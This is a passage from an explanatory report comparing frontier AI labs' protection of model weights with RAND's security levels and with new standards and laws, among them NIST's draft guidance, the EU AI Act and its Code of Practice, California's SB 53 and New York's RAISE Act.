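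These accounts differ too much to rank the labs. A company may have good security that it doesn't describe, or may apply its published controls badly. Labs also have a legitimate reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. But a lab could name its cipher and confirm that it keeps its keys in an HSM without helping an attacker much, because AES is secure even when the attacker knows that a file uses it.

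### Estimates of the labs' current level

Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk published on 30 May, that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few advanced labs might be starting on parts of SL4, while some were still at a much lower level. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and works with people in the industry, so she is better informed than most outsiders. But she presented this as her own estimate and noted that nobody states such levels publicly.

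In the same talk, she said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected labs to restrict weights to data centres. SL2 prohibits any copy on a local device, so a lab that still allowed this had not fully met SL2.

The International AI Safety Report found in 2026 that developers' security commitments vary and that some developers have made none. This is compatible with Thiergart's estimate, which describes what labs do rather than what they promise. A lab can have decent security without a public commitment, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to.

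Thiergart's estimate is also more than a year old. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 only eight days before the talk appeared. Lab security has probably improved since then, and so have the AI tools available to attackers. No independent group has published a newer assessment of each lab against RAND's levels.

### New standards for AI data centres

#### RAND's framework for SL3

RAND's 2024 security levels were a calibration aid, and labs had to work out many of the details of reaching them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, turns level 3 into a framework of 262 security controls. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and are meant to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders.

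RAND adapted the controls from NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue that US government agencies use to secure their systems. Many auditors and security engineers already know it, so a lab can reuse existing policies and evidence. The catalogue covers encryption, key management and physical protection.

RAND estimates that a lab could put the controls in place step by step within 6 to 12 months. A lab starting with none would have to add 22 to 44 a month, but a lab at SL2 should already have many of them. The estimate seems optimistic for a company that has to renegotiate its data centre contracts or rebuild its research tools. It is more realistic for one that rents from a large provider and controls its own software.

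The framework is voluntary. It may be most useful for letting a lab, a customer or a regulator ask which of the 262 controls are in place, when previously they could only ask whether a lab was "around SL3".

#### What older standards miss

The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most common security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It looked at SOC 2, ISO 27001, several NIST publications and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. Its main finding is that none of these standards was designed for AI training, though it considers many of their controls essential.

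Part of the problem is that the standards don't define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, and there are no common terms for incidents such as the theft of weights or tampering with a checkpoint. A company can therefore pass an audit that examines its customer database thoroughly but its checkpoint store only briefly. The foundation says this leaves labs to treat their sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls, with no consistent way to prove that those controls work.

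Cost also affects how a lab responds to an attack. A security team can disconnect a suspicious machine from an office network and investigate, but doing so in a training cluster may stop work on thousands of accelerators. The team therefore has to weigh the risk of theft against the loss of expensive computing time. The foundation recommends writing plans for AI-specific incidents in advance, so that nobody has to make this decision for the first time during a break-in.

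For now, the foundation suggests starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where AI hardware needs different controls. RAND's SL3 framework takes much the same approach. The foundation studied only training sites with a single owner and a single user, and it expects arrangements with several companies to be more complicated. Most of the sites that Anthropic and OpenAI rent involve several companies.

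#### NIST's draft on AI data centres

NIST released SP 800-239, its draft analysis of AI data centre security, on 27 July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson write that the field currently lacks established standards and best practices, and their draft is a first step towards them. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidelines, and identifies where the threats differ.

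This draft of official US guidance covers only the computing environment, which includes access, management, computation and storage. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff to a separate effort.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend several measures that matter for weights, including monitoring who accesses models, requiring human approval for critical actions, and checking all requests, even those from inside the network. They also discuss confidential computing and note that some high-security sites could limit how fast data leaves. Unlike RAND, they give no key lengths or numerical limits.

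The draft also describes a "trust dilemma" on shared machines. The lab wants to hide its weights from the cloud provider, the provider wants to make sure the lab's software isn't malicious, and the customer using the model wants to keep its data private from both. Measures that help one of them can hinder another. For example, a provider that can't see into a protected virtual machine can't easily scan it for malware.

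The finished guidelines will be voluntary for companies. They could still become influential if customers ask for them or government contracts require them, as has happened with other NIST publications.

### The EU's law and its code of practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

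The duty is binding and covers buildings as well as software, but "adequate" could mean many things, and the article doesn't mention encryption. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these measures, and Meta refused to sign.

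The code is much more specific about unreleased weights than the Act. Signatories agree to:

- keep track of every stored copy and prevent copying to devices they don't manage
- encrypt weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys in a trusted platform module, a security chip attached to a computer
- decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off
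- use confidential computing where appropriate
- restrict entry to data centres to the staff who need it, and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices

The encryption strength matches RAND's SL2. RAND's scale adds regular inspections only at SL3 and confidential computing only at SL4, although the phrase "where appropriate" gives companies considerable discretion. The rule on decryption would also cover the readable copies that serving software leaves on local disks, which RAND's SL2 list doesn't address directly.

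A signatory may replace these measures with others that achieve the same objectives. For example, a lab that uses a large cloud provider might keep its outer key in the provider's HSMs instead of in a chip on each server. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

Signatories must also state which attackers their security should stop, and the list has to include insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. Among insiders, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers only those without access to the systems that process weights. Whether this satisfies the code depends on how the EU's AI Office, which supervises the code, interprets "insider threats".

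Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that its security is adequate.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

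The law doesn't specify those practices. It doesn't require encryption or mention guards or data centres. A developer that wrote only "we encrypt our weights and limit access" would have disclosed something, though regulators might reasonably ask for more.

Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers weight protection, tests for dangerous capabilities and incident response.

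Before SB 53, a lab that broke its own security promises risked mainly its reputation. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that developers would face monetary penalties for failing to keep the commitments in their frameworks. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing. The penalties may also encourage companies to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break. Developers can redact details from the public versions of their frameworks to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity.

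Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. The law's specific provision on weights covers unauthorised access or theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a criminal group copied a model and nobody had yet been harmed, that provision wouldn't require the lab to report it. The EU code is stricter here and calls for signatories to send an initial report of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it.

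New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required "administrative, technical and physical" cybersecurity protections. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the amended act lets developers choose their own security measures.

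| Rule | Binding? | Names encryption of weights? | Names physical protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 framework | No | Yes, through the NIST catalogue it adapts | Yes, through the same catalogue |
| NIST's SP 800-239 draft | No | Only in general terms | No, leaves it to a separate effort |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | Yes, in general terms |
| EU Code of Practice | Only as a way for signatories to show compliance | Yes, at least 256-bit | Yes, restricted entry and inspections |
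| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | No | No |

A US lab that doesn't sell in Europe could therefore meet both state laws without encrypting any checkpoints, provided its published framework didn't promise to. A lab is unlikely to leave them unencrypted, because cloud storage encrypts files automatically and the lab has strong commercial reasons to protect its weights. The state laws matter more for measures that labs might skip because they are expensive or slow down research, but labs set their own requirements for those measures.

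Other industries have stricter arrangements. RAND has studied how compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards, to find lessons for the US government and AI developers. A comparable regime for frontier labs would need an agreed standard, which RAND's 262 controls might provide, and inspectors who could check the labs' systems instead of their documents.
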